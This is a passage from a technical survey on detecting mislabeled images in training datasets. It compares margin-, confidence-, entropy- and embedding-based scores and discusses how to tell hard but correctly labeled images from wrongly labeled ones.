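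AUM(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [ z_y(x) − max_{k≠y} zₖ(x) ].

With softmax, the margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the recorded label's probability to the largest other probability. For the mislabeled dog at epoch 2, that is ln(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. Its margin averages −2.53 over the four epochs, compared with 3.47 for the clear dog.

Low margins come from conflicting gradients. Suppose a picture of a bird is labeled "dog". Its own gradient raises the dog logit, while the gradients of many correctly labeled birds raise the bird logit for similar pictures. For most of training, the correctly labeled birds have the larger effect. Margins at single epochs are noisy, and the margins of a clean and a mislabeled image can cross several times, but Pleiss and colleagues found that the running averages separated after the first few epochs.

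To decide which images in the ranking are mislabeled, the method adds deliberate labeling errors. In a dataset of N images and K classes, it moves N/(K + 1) random images into an extra class. The network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, so these images show what margins to expect from mislabeled images. Any other image that scores at or below the 99th percentile of this group counts as mislabeled. A second run moves a different set of images into the extra class, so that the images moved in the first run can also be checked. Both runs stop before the first drop in the learning rate, to limit memorization.

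Such a detector is judged by its precision, the share of flagged images that are really mislabeled, and its recall, the share of mislabeled images it flags. With heavy uniform noise, both were consistently at least 90%. The hardest case was low noise in datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

Recall also fell when the errors were systematic. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by changing labels only to the next class in a fixed order, so that every mislabeled bird, for example, might be labeled a dog. If 40% of birds are labeled as dogs, the network learns to output about 60% bird and 40% dog for all birds. A mislabeled bird then has a margin of around ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4, which is well above that of the fakes, so the method misses it. The method still worked at a 20% error rate, but its recall dropped at 30% and 40%. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that such extreme noise is uncommon in practice.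 That may be true of whole datasets, but individual classes can be this noisy, as pine trees are in CIFAR-100N.

### Data Maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, describe each example with two numbers. Confidence is the mean of pₜ over the T epochs, and variability is its standard deviation:

μ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ and σ = √[ (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − μ)² ].

A Data Map plots variability (σ) on the horizontal axis and confidence (μ) on the vertical axis. Easy examples appear at the top left, with high confidence and low variability. Examples at the bottom left are low on both, meaning that the network consistently assigns a low probability to their given labels, and many of them are mislabeled. The paper calls the high-variability examples on the right "ambiguous" because the network's output for them changes during training, though people may well agree on their labels.

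Swayamdipta and colleagues developed the method on text. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, drew the same kind of map for ImageNet and found a similar crescent shape. They also found that many images start at the bottom left, move right along the crescent as the network begins to learn them, and end at the top left once it has. An image's position therefore depends on when training stops, and an image that looks hard early on can look easy later.

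### Which pictures the scores separate

| Score | Clear dog | Ambiguous animal | Mislabeled dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.04 | 0.65 | 2.61 |
| EL2N at epoch 2 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| EL2N at epoch 3 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 (never learned) |
| Average margin | 3.47 | 0.23 | −2.53 |
| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Variability | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

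Average loss, average margin and confidence put the three pictures in the same order, with the ambiguous animal in the middle. Variability picks out the ambiguous animal but gives the other two the same value. The forgetting count does the same unless never-learned images are treated separately. This is why Data Maps need both confidence and variability.

The example is simpler than real data. A correctly labeled dog of a rare, wolf-like breed could produce the same four probabilities as the mislabeled dog, and therefore the same value for every score. A waterbird on land could do the same if the network has learned the background first.

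### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid the problem of memorization in a different way, by using predictions only for images that the network did not train on. To get these for a whole dataset, they split it into parts, train a network on all parts but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat this for each part.

The method then sets a threshold for every class j, which is the average probability of class j among the images that carry label j:

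tⱼ = average of pⱼ(x) over all x with recorded label j.

If an image has label i but its predicted probability for another class j reaches that class's threshold, tⱼ, it is counted as a probable j that was mislabeled. If several classes reach their thresholds, the image is counted under the most probable one. A table of these counts, with recorded labels as rows and probable true labels as columns, estimates how often people confuse each pair of classes. The images counted off the diagonal are the suspected label errors.

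Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for dogs and 0.70 for wolves. A picture labeled "wolf" with a dog probability of 0.95 is a suspected error. With a dog probability of 0.80 it is not, even though "dog" is still the more likely class, because 0.80 is below the dog threshold. A picture with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for the two classes reaches neither threshold and is left out of the table. Separate thresholds also keep the method from flagging a whole class just because the network tends to give it lower probabilities.

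Such caution has a price. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, tested the standard software for confident learning, Cleanlab, on medical images and found that it achieved high precision by missing many errors. Their own method, ALED, uses a trained network's internal features instead of its final probabilities, since they expect the last layer to overfit wrong labels most. They reduce the features to a few dimensions and fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each of two classes, with an estimator that resists outliers. An image is suspect if its features are much more likely under the other class than under its own:

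f_other(z) / f_recorded(z) > τ.

ALED found markedly more of the errors without losing precision. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

### The H-CAT benchmark

Most of the papers that introduced these scores tested them on different data, so their results are hard to compare. The broadest controlled comparison probably comes from H-CAT, a toolkit that Seedat and colleagues built around their taxonomy of hard examples. They took mostly clean datasets, made a known share of the examples hard, and checked whether each score ranked those examples as the hardest. They tested 13 scores on eight kinds of hardness (the appendix has results for nine), using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. They also varied the share of hard examples, the network and the random seed, which gave over 14,000 setups.

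The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all cutoffs, so no method benefits from a favorable choice of cutoff. Scores based on confidence or margins, including Data Maps and area under the margin, did best overall. They were also among the most stable, ranking images in nearly the same order from run to run. Gradient-based scores such as GraNd did well when few examples were hard but did worse than simpler methods when more were.

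Among the kinds of hard examples, uniform label noise and completely unrelated pictures were the easiest to detect, while image-dependent noise and atypical pictures were harder. Older tests on uniform noise therefore probably make the methods look better than they are. All methods performed worse as the share of hard examples rose toward one half, and Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when that share is low. A smaller test on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked gave broadly the same results.

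Methods from the same family rarely differed significantly. Data-IQ, a relative of Data Maps, replaces variability with the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ). But H-CAT ranks hard examples for both methods mainly by confidence, which they define in the same way, so they were nearly guaranteed to get similar results.

The weak results for GraNd may partly reflect how H-CAT used it. The benchmark covers only methods that need a single training run, so it presumably left out the ten-run averaging that Paul and colleagues recommend. In practice, this matters only to someone who has the compute for ten runs.

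The larger limitation is that the hardness is artificial and the images are tiny. Seedat and colleagues chose MNIST and CIFAR-10 because under 0.5% of their labels are wrong. A controlled test needs labels that accurate, and ImageNet doesn't have them. They made the atypical images by shifting or magnifying ordinary ones. The image-dependent noise also seems to be simpler than its name suggests. In the toolkit's published example, a fixed table changes the label 1 to 7 and 5 to 6 regardless of how the particular digit looks, which is class-dependent noise by the usual definition. Human labeling errors cluster among similar images and could be harder to detect than anything in the benchmark.

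### Scoring earlier in training

Many scores need a full training run, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to save computation by removing images. Cho and colleagues designed the DUAL score to work sooner. It builds on an earlier method, Dyn-Unc, which measures how much pₜ varies within a sliding window of epochs and keeps the images that vary most. Early in training, though, the images that vary most are fairly easy ones that the network is just learning. DUAL multiplies the variation by the difficulty, which shifts the choice toward images that the network will still be learning later:

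DUALₖ = (1 − p̄ₖ) · √[ Σⱼ (pₖ₊ⱼ − p̄ₖ)² / (J − 1) ].

Here J is the length of the window, j runs from 0 to J − 1, and p̄ₖ is the average probability in the window that starts at epoch k. The final score is the average over all windows. If the four epochs of the worked example form one window, the clear dog scores 0.002, the ambiguous animal 0.092 and the mislabeled dog 0.034. Unlike most of the other scores, DUAL does not rank the mislabeled image highest.

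Cho and colleagues computed the score after 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while competing methods used 200. On ImageNet, Cho and colleagues needed 60 epochs instead of 90. Training on half of CIFAR-10 gave 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.3% on the full dataset, and the whole procedure took 35.5% less time than ordinary training.

They also tested DUAL on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong. Nearly all of the 10% of images with the lowest scores were mislabeled. With 100 classes, the probability that the model assigns to a wrong label can stay close to zero and hardly change, which would give mislabeled images even lower scores than easy ones. In a clean dataset, however, the lowest scores would belong mostly to easy images, so a low DUAL score alone is not evidence that an image is mislabeled.

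DUAL's best-known result comes more from its sampling method than from its score. With 90% of ImageNet removed, a network trained on the remaining images reached 60.0% accuracy. But this version picked images at random, with odds that shifted toward easier images as more of the dataset was removed. Simply keeping the images with the highest DUAL scores gave 53.1%, barely better than the 52.3% from a purely random choice. On CIFAR-10 at the same level of pruning, the sampling method worked about as well with EL2N scores (87.0%) as with DUAL scores (87.1%). DUAL's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computation.

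### Calibration before detection

Confidence scores also depend on whether the model's confidence means the same thing for every class. When a calibrated model gives images an 80% probability of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do. Models trained on unbalanced data are often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, so correctly labeled images from rare classes look mislabeled.

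In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) correct the model's probabilities before computing the scores. They set aside a small labeled sample, use it to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into its observed accuracy, and apply the curve to the model's outputs. In their illustration, 10 of 100 points belong to the minority class and each class has five wrong labels. The ten most suspicious points were the entire minority class before calibration, but the detector flagged points from both classes afterward.

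They then tested four detectors, among them area under the margin (computed from probabilities instead of logits) and a version of Cleanlab, on 19 datasets. They removed the most suspicious examples and trained a final classifier on the rest. Calibration significantly lowered the classifier's test loss for all four detectors. It began to help with a few dozen labeled examples, and the benefit leveled off once there were hundreds.

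The set-aside sample needs correct labels. Chibane and colleagues describe calibration as beneficial even when that sample contains errors, but in that case their calibrated detectors did only about as well as uncalibrated ones. All 19 datasets contain text or tables, and the models were linear classifiers. The imbalance that calibration corrects also occurs in image datasets, but how much calibration would help with a deep network trained on images is unknown.

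## Can a hard but correctly labeled image be told apart from a mislabeled one?

A correctly labeled husky that looks like a wolf can have the same loss as a wolf mislabeled "husky". A filter that relies only on the loss must then keep both images or discard both, even though the husky helps the network learn the boundary between the classes.

### How many of the hardest images are mislabeled?

Guo measured this in November 2026 with 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation images. The main results come from 66 networks trained with ImageNet's labels but not on the validation images, so they could not have memorized those images' labels. The table covers the images with a settled ReImageNet annotation, which is the standard for whether a label is wrong. The split in the last two rows is calculated from Guo's percentages.

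| Images | Total | Wrong label | Correct label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,912 | 5,410 | 43,502 | 11.1% |
| One standard network (ResNet-50) fails | 11,518 | about 3,180 | about 8,340 | 27.6% |
| All 66 networks fail | 1,833 | about 1,120 | about 710 | 61% |

Guo calls such a selection a failure screen, and the images that the networks get wrong are its survivors. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is

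θ = π · c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels among all images, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. For the strictest screen, π is 11.1%, c is 1,120 / 5,410, or 20.7%, and f is 1,833 / 48,912, or 3.7%. Wrongly labeled images therefore survive about 5.5 times as often as images in general, which raises their share from 11.1% to 61%. The screen drops most of the wrong labels too, but it drops over 98% of the correct ones.

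Another 26% of the images that all 66 networks get wrong are correctly labeled but show several labeled objects, so a network can name one that is present and still be marked wrong. Only 11% are correctly labeled pictures of a single object for which no network names a class that is present. Collecting the images that every model fails therefore yields few of the unusual views and rare breeds that people usually mean by hard images.

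The 61% rises to 69% under ReaL, the earlier relabeling of the same images. It changes little without the all-or-nothing rule. When Guo instead ranked images by the 66 networks' average probability for the recorded label and took the same number from the bottom, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% of the images were the same as before. A very strict search for hard images therefore finds mostly mislabeled ones.

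The overlap is larger for better networks. When the prediction of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, differs from the label, the label is wrong 18% of the time. For the most accurate of the 66 networks, the share is 42%, because that network misclassifies fewer correctly labeled images.

### When strict screens collect fewer or more errors

Guo fitted a curve to predict the share of wrong labels from the share of images that survive. It assumes that c is proportional to a power of f, which gives

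θ = π · A · f^(β − 1).

When a screen is made stricter by adding networks, β is 0.58, so the share of wrong labels among the remaining images grows by a factor of 2^0.42, or 1.34, each time the number of those images halves. On ImageNet's validation images, the curve was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each of two model families that Guo had not used to fit it.

Some screens differ greatly from it. The first three rows below are for ImageNet's validation images, screened with the selection rules of published benchmarks. The last two are for ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images collected in the same way as the validation set.

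| Screen | Images that survive | Predicted share wrong | Measured share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 networks fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

ImageNet-A's rule lets the network choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. This prevents many errors, such as mistaking a husky for a wolf when "wolf" is not an option. It prevents them about equally often for correctly labeled and mislabeled images, so fewer images pass the screen but the share with wrong labels stays about the same. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the images passed and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four percentage points of the prediction.

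On CIFAR-10 the curve errs in the other direction, predicting too few mislabeled images. Only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the most common human vote, but about half of the images that survive the strictest screens are mislabeled (7 of 13 in one case). This is probably because the best classifiers almost never fail on a correctly labeled CIFAR-10 image, so few such images survive. The strict screens on ImageNet-V2 also collected more mislabeled images than predicted. The curve is therefore a poor substitute for checking a sample of the surviving images in a new dataset.

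### Distance from the class average

Testing whether a method discards hard images along with mislabeled ones requires knowing which images are hard and which are mislabeled. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, created datasets where this is known. In TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they gave every class one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of label noise. At the highest noise level, they replaced 40% of the labels at random. Over the whole dataset, 20% of the labels were wrong.

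They made classes hard in three ways, with a separate dataset for each. In the first, hard classes had fewer images, down to a sixteenth of the normal number. In the second, all classes were equally large, but the easy ones consisted mostly of altered copies of a few photographs, while the hard ones kept their full variety. In the third, they changed the pixels of each image slightly, so that an accurate pretrained network placed it closer to another class but still classified it correctly.

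Loss and average margin got worse with both hardness and noise. Forouzesh and Thiran therefore proposed a different signal, which they call static centroid distance:

SCD(x, y) = ‖h(x) − o_y‖₂.

Here h(x) is the list of features that the network's last layer receives for image x, and o_y is the average of these lists over all images with label y. The distance between h(x) and o_y is measured when training accuracy first reaches 50%. By then, the features of hard images have begun to move toward those of their class, while the features of a mislabeled image are still unlike those of other images with its label. This distance grew with noise but not with hardness.

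Their full method combines the distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label. It fits three overlapping bell-shaped clusters to these two numbers and discards the cluster where the distance is large and the share is low. Each cell below gives the share of wrong labels that a method caught, followed by the share of the hardest correctly labeled images that it kept.

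| Method | Small classes | Varied classes | Near another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, cut at the median | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Total loss, split into two clusters | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
| Distance and accuracy, three clusters | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

The filter in the first row caught most of the wrong labels in the first dataset but also discarded nearly every image from the smallest classes. This was partly due to the cutoff. Cutting at the median discards half the dataset when only a fifth of the labels are wrong, and Pleiss and colleagues choose their cutoff for this score differently.

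The new method performs the most evenly of the three but is not clearly the best. It missed more than half of the wrong labels in the first two datasets, and the split on total loss did better on both measures for varied classes. The new method's main advantage is with small classes, where the other two methods discarded nearly all the hard images.

That advantage may not carry over to rare images within a large class. In these datasets, whole classes are hard, so the images of a small class can still cluster around their own average. A gull in a forest is instead averaged with a thousand gulls and ducks on water in the same class. If the network's features include the background, the gull could be as far from that average as a mislabeled bird would be.

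### Changes during training

Two images with the same loss can have different training histories. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) track the gap between the probability of the recorded label and the probability of each other class during training. In this invented example, both images are labeled "dog", and the network chooses among ten classes.

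| Picture | Class | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 15 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dog | Dog | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| | Cat | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mislabeled cat | Dog | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| | Cat | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The probability of "dog" and the loss are the same for both pictures at every epoch. But the gap between dog and cat narrows from −0.10 to −0.01 for the hard dog and widens from −0.10 to −0.22 for the mislabeled cat.

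The cause is the same as for low margins. Early in training, the gradients of the correctly labeled images outweigh those of the mislabeled ones, so the probability of the true class tends to rise fastest, even while it is still low.

Pan and colleagues apply the Mann-Kendall test, a standard test for trends, to each gap. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. If all the gaps show a significant upward trend, they treat the label as correct. They use the test to recover images that another method has rejected. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-100 when the other method splits images into two groups by loss.

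| Wrong labels | Correctly labeled images kept | Wrong labels among the kept images |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 71% → 83% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| 50%, random | 69% → 80% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| 40%, always the next class in a group of similar ones | 64% → 82% | 1.4% → 3.5% |
| 40%, human errors | 73% → 85% | 10.5% → 13.0% |

In every row, the test recovers a good number of correctly labeled images that had been rejected because of their loss. The benefit depends on which method the test is combined with. When combined with the average margin, it raised the share of correctly labeled images kept under human labeling errors only from 84.7% to 85.7%, perhaps because the margin already accounts for the strongest competing class.

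The training history can also be used to measure how uncertain the network is and check whether it agrees with the label. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty with entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. They found that entropy falls steadily for most correctly labeled images and stays high for mislabeled ones, but that hard images with correct labels can have almost the same entropy curve as mislabeled ones. They therefore add up the entropy over training, counting it as positive in epochs when the network predicts the recorded label and negative when it does not.

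If the network eventually learns a hard image, the image's values start negative and later turn positive, so they partly cancel, while a mislabeled image's values stay negative. In the earlier dog-and-wolf example, the clear dog scores 0.65, the ambiguous animal −0.15 and the mislabeled dog −1.09.

With two classes, if a network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.40 in each of four epochs, the total score is −2.69. If it gives the label a probability of only 0.01 each time, the total is −0.22, although the label is then far more likely to be wrong. The method therefore works only if networks remain unsure about mislabeled images. Li and colleagues observed this uncertainty on medical images, where classes are easy to confuse.

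The main tests used images of skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue, with artificial errors in 10% to 50% of the labels. The signed score beat ten other methods at every noise level on F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. When 20% of the skin-lesion labels were changed to other classes based on a network's confusions, the signed score reached an F1 of 59%, compared with 57% for the average margin and 45% for entropy without the sign. Most of the information evidently comes from whether the prediction agrees with the label. An F1 score over all images doesn't show how many of the false alarms were hard images, the error the sign was meant to prevent.

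### Similar classes and smaller weights

A filter could also treat a mistake between similar classes more leniently than one between unrelated classes. *LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) does this for text. It divides each negative margin by a weight that a second network learns, and the weight is larger when the recorded and predicted labels are more closely related. In one example, a sentence is labeled "fear" but the network prefers "anger", with a margin of −0.6. Since the two emotions are close, the adjusted margin is −0.67. For another sentence with the same label and margin, the network prefers "trust", and the adjusted margin is −1.15.

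Sosea and Caragea keep every example in the dataset but give less weight in the loss to those whose average adjusted margin is below the mean of all the negative ones. With 20% of the labels shuffled at random, this produced better classifiers on all ten text datasets than removing examples by average margin. They leave images to future work.

For images, *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) also changes weights instead of removing anything. It sorts images into easy, moderate and hard by the network's confidence and its agreement with the label. An image counts as hard if the network confidently predicts a different label, and mislabeled images have no separate group. Three numbers, adjusted throughout training, control how much weight each group gets. This avoids an irreversible decision about each image, but it doesn't distinguish a husky that looks like a wolf from a wolf mislabeled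 as a husky.

Leniency toward similar classes protects a correctly labeled husky that looks like a wolf, but also a wolf that someone mistook for a husky, which is a common kind of labeling mistake.

### When the wrong label is plausible

With image-dependent noise, a wrong label can have a lower loss than a correct one. For example, if 100 of 5,000 truck images are blurred and people labeled 60 of the blurred ones "car", only 1.2% of the trucks have a wrong label. But a network that has learned the pattern gives each blurred truck a 60% probability of "car". The 60 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.51 and the 40 correct ones a loss of 0.92, so a filter that removes high-loss images would discard the correct labels first.

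The newer signals have the same weakness. The gradients of the 60 wrong labels now outweigh those of the 40 correct ones, so the score for "car" would rise fastest for the blurred trucks. Signed entropy would be positive for the wrong labels and negative for the correct ones. Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that the true label is more common than any other, which is false for these trucks.

Their results on human errors fit this account. Of the images kept with the help of the trend test, 3.5% were mislabeled when the errors followed a fixed rule between classes and 13.0% when people had made them, although the overall error rates were nearly the same. These figures and the error rates imply that about 5% of the wrong labels were kept in the first case and 19% in the second. When people had made the errors, about a quarter of the images that the trend test added on balance were mislabeled.

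The human errors are also spread differently over the classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of image-dependence. Some of them may not be errors, because they are judged against CIFAR-100's original labels and some of its images show several classes. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the H-CAT benchmark, where image-dependent noise was harder to detect than uniform noise.

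Li and colleagues tested signed entropy on the same human labels and reached an F1 score of 81%, compared with 79% for the best competitor and 75% for the average margin. Flagging every image would give 57% at this error rate. On chest X-rays labeled from radiology reports, with the majority vote of five radiologists taken as the truth, signed entropy scored 84% and the average margin 80%. The method still works on real errors, though its lead over older methods is modest.

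Forouzesh and Thiran used only random errors in their controlled datasets. They also applied their method to CIFAR-10N, where it discarded 10% of the images, close to the true error rate of 9%. The similar rates don't show that the discarded images were the mislabeled ones. A comparison with the original CIFAR-10 labels would have shown how many errors the method caught, but not how many hard, correctly labeled images it discarded.

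### Ambiguous images and human checks

Better detection would not help with an ambiguous image. If 55% of careful people would call an animal a dog and 45% a wolf, even an ideal model would give the label "wolf" a slightly worse score, although neither label is a mistake. Whether to accept both labels, keep only the majority's choice or drop the image depends on what the labels are for, which cannot be determined from the training history. Li and colleagues therefore leave disagreement between annotators outside the scope of their method.

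A person can answer "both" or "none of these classes", which a score can't express. Guo used the two relabelings to pick out images that are hard but correctly labeled. Of the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks fail on, both relabelings confirm that 444 show the labeled class and no other. Another 36 models averaged 44% accuracy on these 444, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the whole validation set. So some correctly labeled images are hard, but they made up only about 8% of the 5,735.

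The two relabelings agree less often on harder images. Of the images that all 66 networks misclassify, ReImageNet marks about 240 as correctly labeled pictures of a single object, but the two relabelings together confirm only 41.

One person's opinion is a weak check on a label. Guo asked a volunteer to judge 450 items without seeing any model's answers, and the volunteer marked 28% of them unclear. Among control images whose status both relabelings agreed on, the volunteer rejected no correct labels but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones. Of the 200 ImageNet-A images, the volunteer found 60 unclear and judged 10% of the rest to be mislabeled. The true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how one counts the unclear images. Collecting many votes per image, as Peterson and colleagues did for CIFAR-10H, is more reliable.

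Since that is expensive, the natural compromise is to have people check only the images that a score flags. This recovers hard images that a filter would have thrown away, but it misses wrong labels that the network also predicts. In Guo's data, a single ResNet-50 predicts the recorded label for about 2,230 of the 5,410 wrongly labeled images. These images aren't hard for the network, so people would find them only by also checking images that no score had flagged.

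## How can such images be found without training the downstream model?

Once a classifier has memorized wrong labels, its loss and predictions no longer reveal them. Training-free methods avoid this by using a network pretrained on other images, which cannot have memorized the labels because it has never seen them. They pass each image through this network once, without further training, to get an embedding.

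"Without training" thus refers only to the dataset being checked, since the pretrained network itself needed a great deal of training. Two such networks recur below: CLIP, the image-and-text network mentioned earlier, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without text. According to *Zero-Shot Coreset Selection* (Griffin, Marks and Corso, 2024), embedding a dataset takes less time than one epoch of ordinary training.

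### Neighbor voting

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) introduced the basic method. It assumes that images with similar embeddings usually belong to the same true class. For each image, it finds the k images with the closest embeddings and counts their recorded labels. In the voting version, an image is suspect if the most common label among its neighbors differs from its own. The method repeats this 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and flags any image that was suspect in more than half of the runs.

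The ranking version gives each image a score instead. If ŷ is the list of label shares among the neighbors and j is the image's recorded label, the score is

Score = ŷⱼ / ‖ŷ‖₂.

The method flags the lowest-scoring images in each recorded class. It sets the number to flag by estimating the class's error rate from how often neighboring images share a label.

These invented pictures have k = 10, the value that Zhu and colleagues use throughout.

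| Picture | Recorded label | Labels of the ten neighbors | Vote | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | Dog | 10 dog | Keep | 1.00 |
| Mislabeled dog | Wolf | 10 dog | Flag | 0.00 |
| Husky that resembles a wolf | Dog | 2 dog, 8 wolf | Flag | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous animal | Dog | 5 dog, 5 wolf | Tie | 0.71 |
| Rare breed of dog | Dog | 4 dog, 2 wolf, 2 fox, 2 cat | Keep | 0.76 |

The score divides by ‖ŷ‖₂ to account for how the other votes are spread. The rare dog has fewer dogs among its neighbors than the ambiguous animal does, but it scores slightly higher because no other class gets a large share of the votes.

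Neighbor voting has the problem described in the previous section if the embedding places huskies among wolves. Separating the two animals requires a better embedding, because the voting rule cannot do it.

### How often is a correct label outvoted?

Suppose that a dataset has two classes, that 20% of its labels are wrong at random, and that an image's ten neighbors all belong to its true class. Each neighbor then has a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. A correct label loses the vote if six or more neighbors are wrong, and it loses half of the five-to-five ties. With q for the error rate, the probability is

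Σₘ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, m) qᵐ (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵐ + ½ C(10, 5) q⁵ (1 − q)⁵.

For q = 0.2, this is 0.6% + 1.3%, or about 2%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the vote would wrongly flag about 780 of the 40,000 correct labels and catch about 9,800 of the 10,000 wrong ones. With ten classes, it would wrongly flag only about one correct label in 4,000, because the wrong labels are divided among nine classes and rarely agree with one another.

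Real neighbors don't all belong to the same class. With CLIP embeddings, Zhu and colleagues found that all the neighbors shared the image's true class for 64% of CIFAR-10 images and only 20% of CIFAR-100 images. They write the share of images for which this fails as δₖ and prove, for two classes and a noise rate of at most e, that

P(vote is correct) ≥ (1 − δₖ) · P(B ≤ k′),

where B is the number of wrong labels among k + 1 images (the neighbors and the image itself) and k′ is the largest number that is still a minority. For ten neighbors and 20% noise, the second factor is 98.8%. With CLIP's 64% for CIFAR-10, the guarantee is only 63%. The bound is pessimistic because it counts a vote as lost whenever a single neighbor belongs to another class, while an actual vote can survive several.

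The formula also gives a reason to keep k small. Using more neighbors averages out random errors, which raises the second factor, but it also brings in images of other classes, which lowers the first. At 40% noise, moving from 5 neighbors to 20 multiplies the second factor by 1.52. With δ₅ at 20%, this move improves the guarantee only if δ₂₀ is below 47%.

The quality of the embeddings matters more than the choice between voting and ranking. On CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, the ranking version reached an F1 score of 87% with CLIP and 80% with a standard network trained on ImageNet. It reached 98% with a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, but the method is unnecessary when those labels are available.

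### When neighbors share the same mistake

The calculation above treats the neighbors' labels as independent. But human errors cluster, so the error rate in one neighborhood can be far above the dataset's average. With two competing labels and ten neighbors of the same true class, the formula gives the following results.

| Wrong labels in the neighborhood | Correct labels that the vote flags | Wrong labels that the vote accepts |
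|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 73% |

The last row describes the blurred trucks from the previous section, where people had labeled 60 as "car" and 40 as "truck". If the embedding groups the blurred trucks together, the vote flags about 29 of the 40 correct labels and accepts about 44 of the 60 wrong ones. The pretrained network does not memorize the wrong labels, but the vote still depends on the recorded labels of nearby images.

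In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) retested the ranking version on CIFAR-10, using five pretrained networks and error rates from 1% to 40%. When the errors were random, F1 rose steadily with the error rate. When all the mislabeled images in a class had the same wrong label, F1 began to fall at the higher rates, which they attribute to images in the same neighborhood sharing that wrong label.

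They also found that the method works poorly when few labels are wrong, because it overestimates the error rate. If 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong but the method estimates 2,500, it will flag 2,500 images, and at least 2,000 of them will be correctly labeled. The original tests on artificial noise used error rates of 30% to 60%, where this weakness hardly shows. Few carefully labeled datasets are that noisy, so the original F1 scores are a poor guide to how the method would perform on them.

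### Neighborhood size, class centers and clusters

A yes-or-no vote discards information about how strongly the neighborhood supports a label. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2025), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, measure this support by the number of neighbors needed for the vote to match the recorded label. They start with the 11 nearest images and add two at a time until the vote matches or they reach 51. The reliability score is one divided by the final number of neighbors, so it ranges from 1/11 (0.09) for a label that matches the first vote to 1/51 (0.02) for one that never matches.

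Their examples, from a photograph collection called STL-10, show two causes of such a conflict. One picture is wrongly labeled "cat", and its nearest neighbors are three pictures of dogs. Another is labeled "ship", but its nearest neighbors are three pictures of birds because it shows a bird with a ship behind it. The label conflict looks the same in both cases, even though the second picture is ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

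Distance to a class center measures how far an image's embedding lies from the average embedding of all images with the same label, such as "dog". A cat mislabeled "dog" will usually be far from that average, but so will a rare breed, so a large distance can reflect either label conflict or rarity. The centroid distance of Forouzesh and Thiran has the same form but uses features from a partly trained classifier instead of a pretrained network.

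Giving each class several centers reduces this confusion, because a rare breed with enough images can have a center of its own. Bozkurt and Ortega (2025), in *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels*, compare such scores with others based on the immediate neighborhood. In one version, a clustering algorithm divides all the images into groups without looking at their labels. The score of an image with label y is then

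η = w · p(y),

where w measures how close the image is to its nearest cluster center relative to the other centers, and p(y) is the share of images in that cluster with label y. If w is 0.9 and 80% of the cluster's labels are "dog" and 20% "wolf", the label "dog" scores 0.72 and "wolf" scores 0.18.

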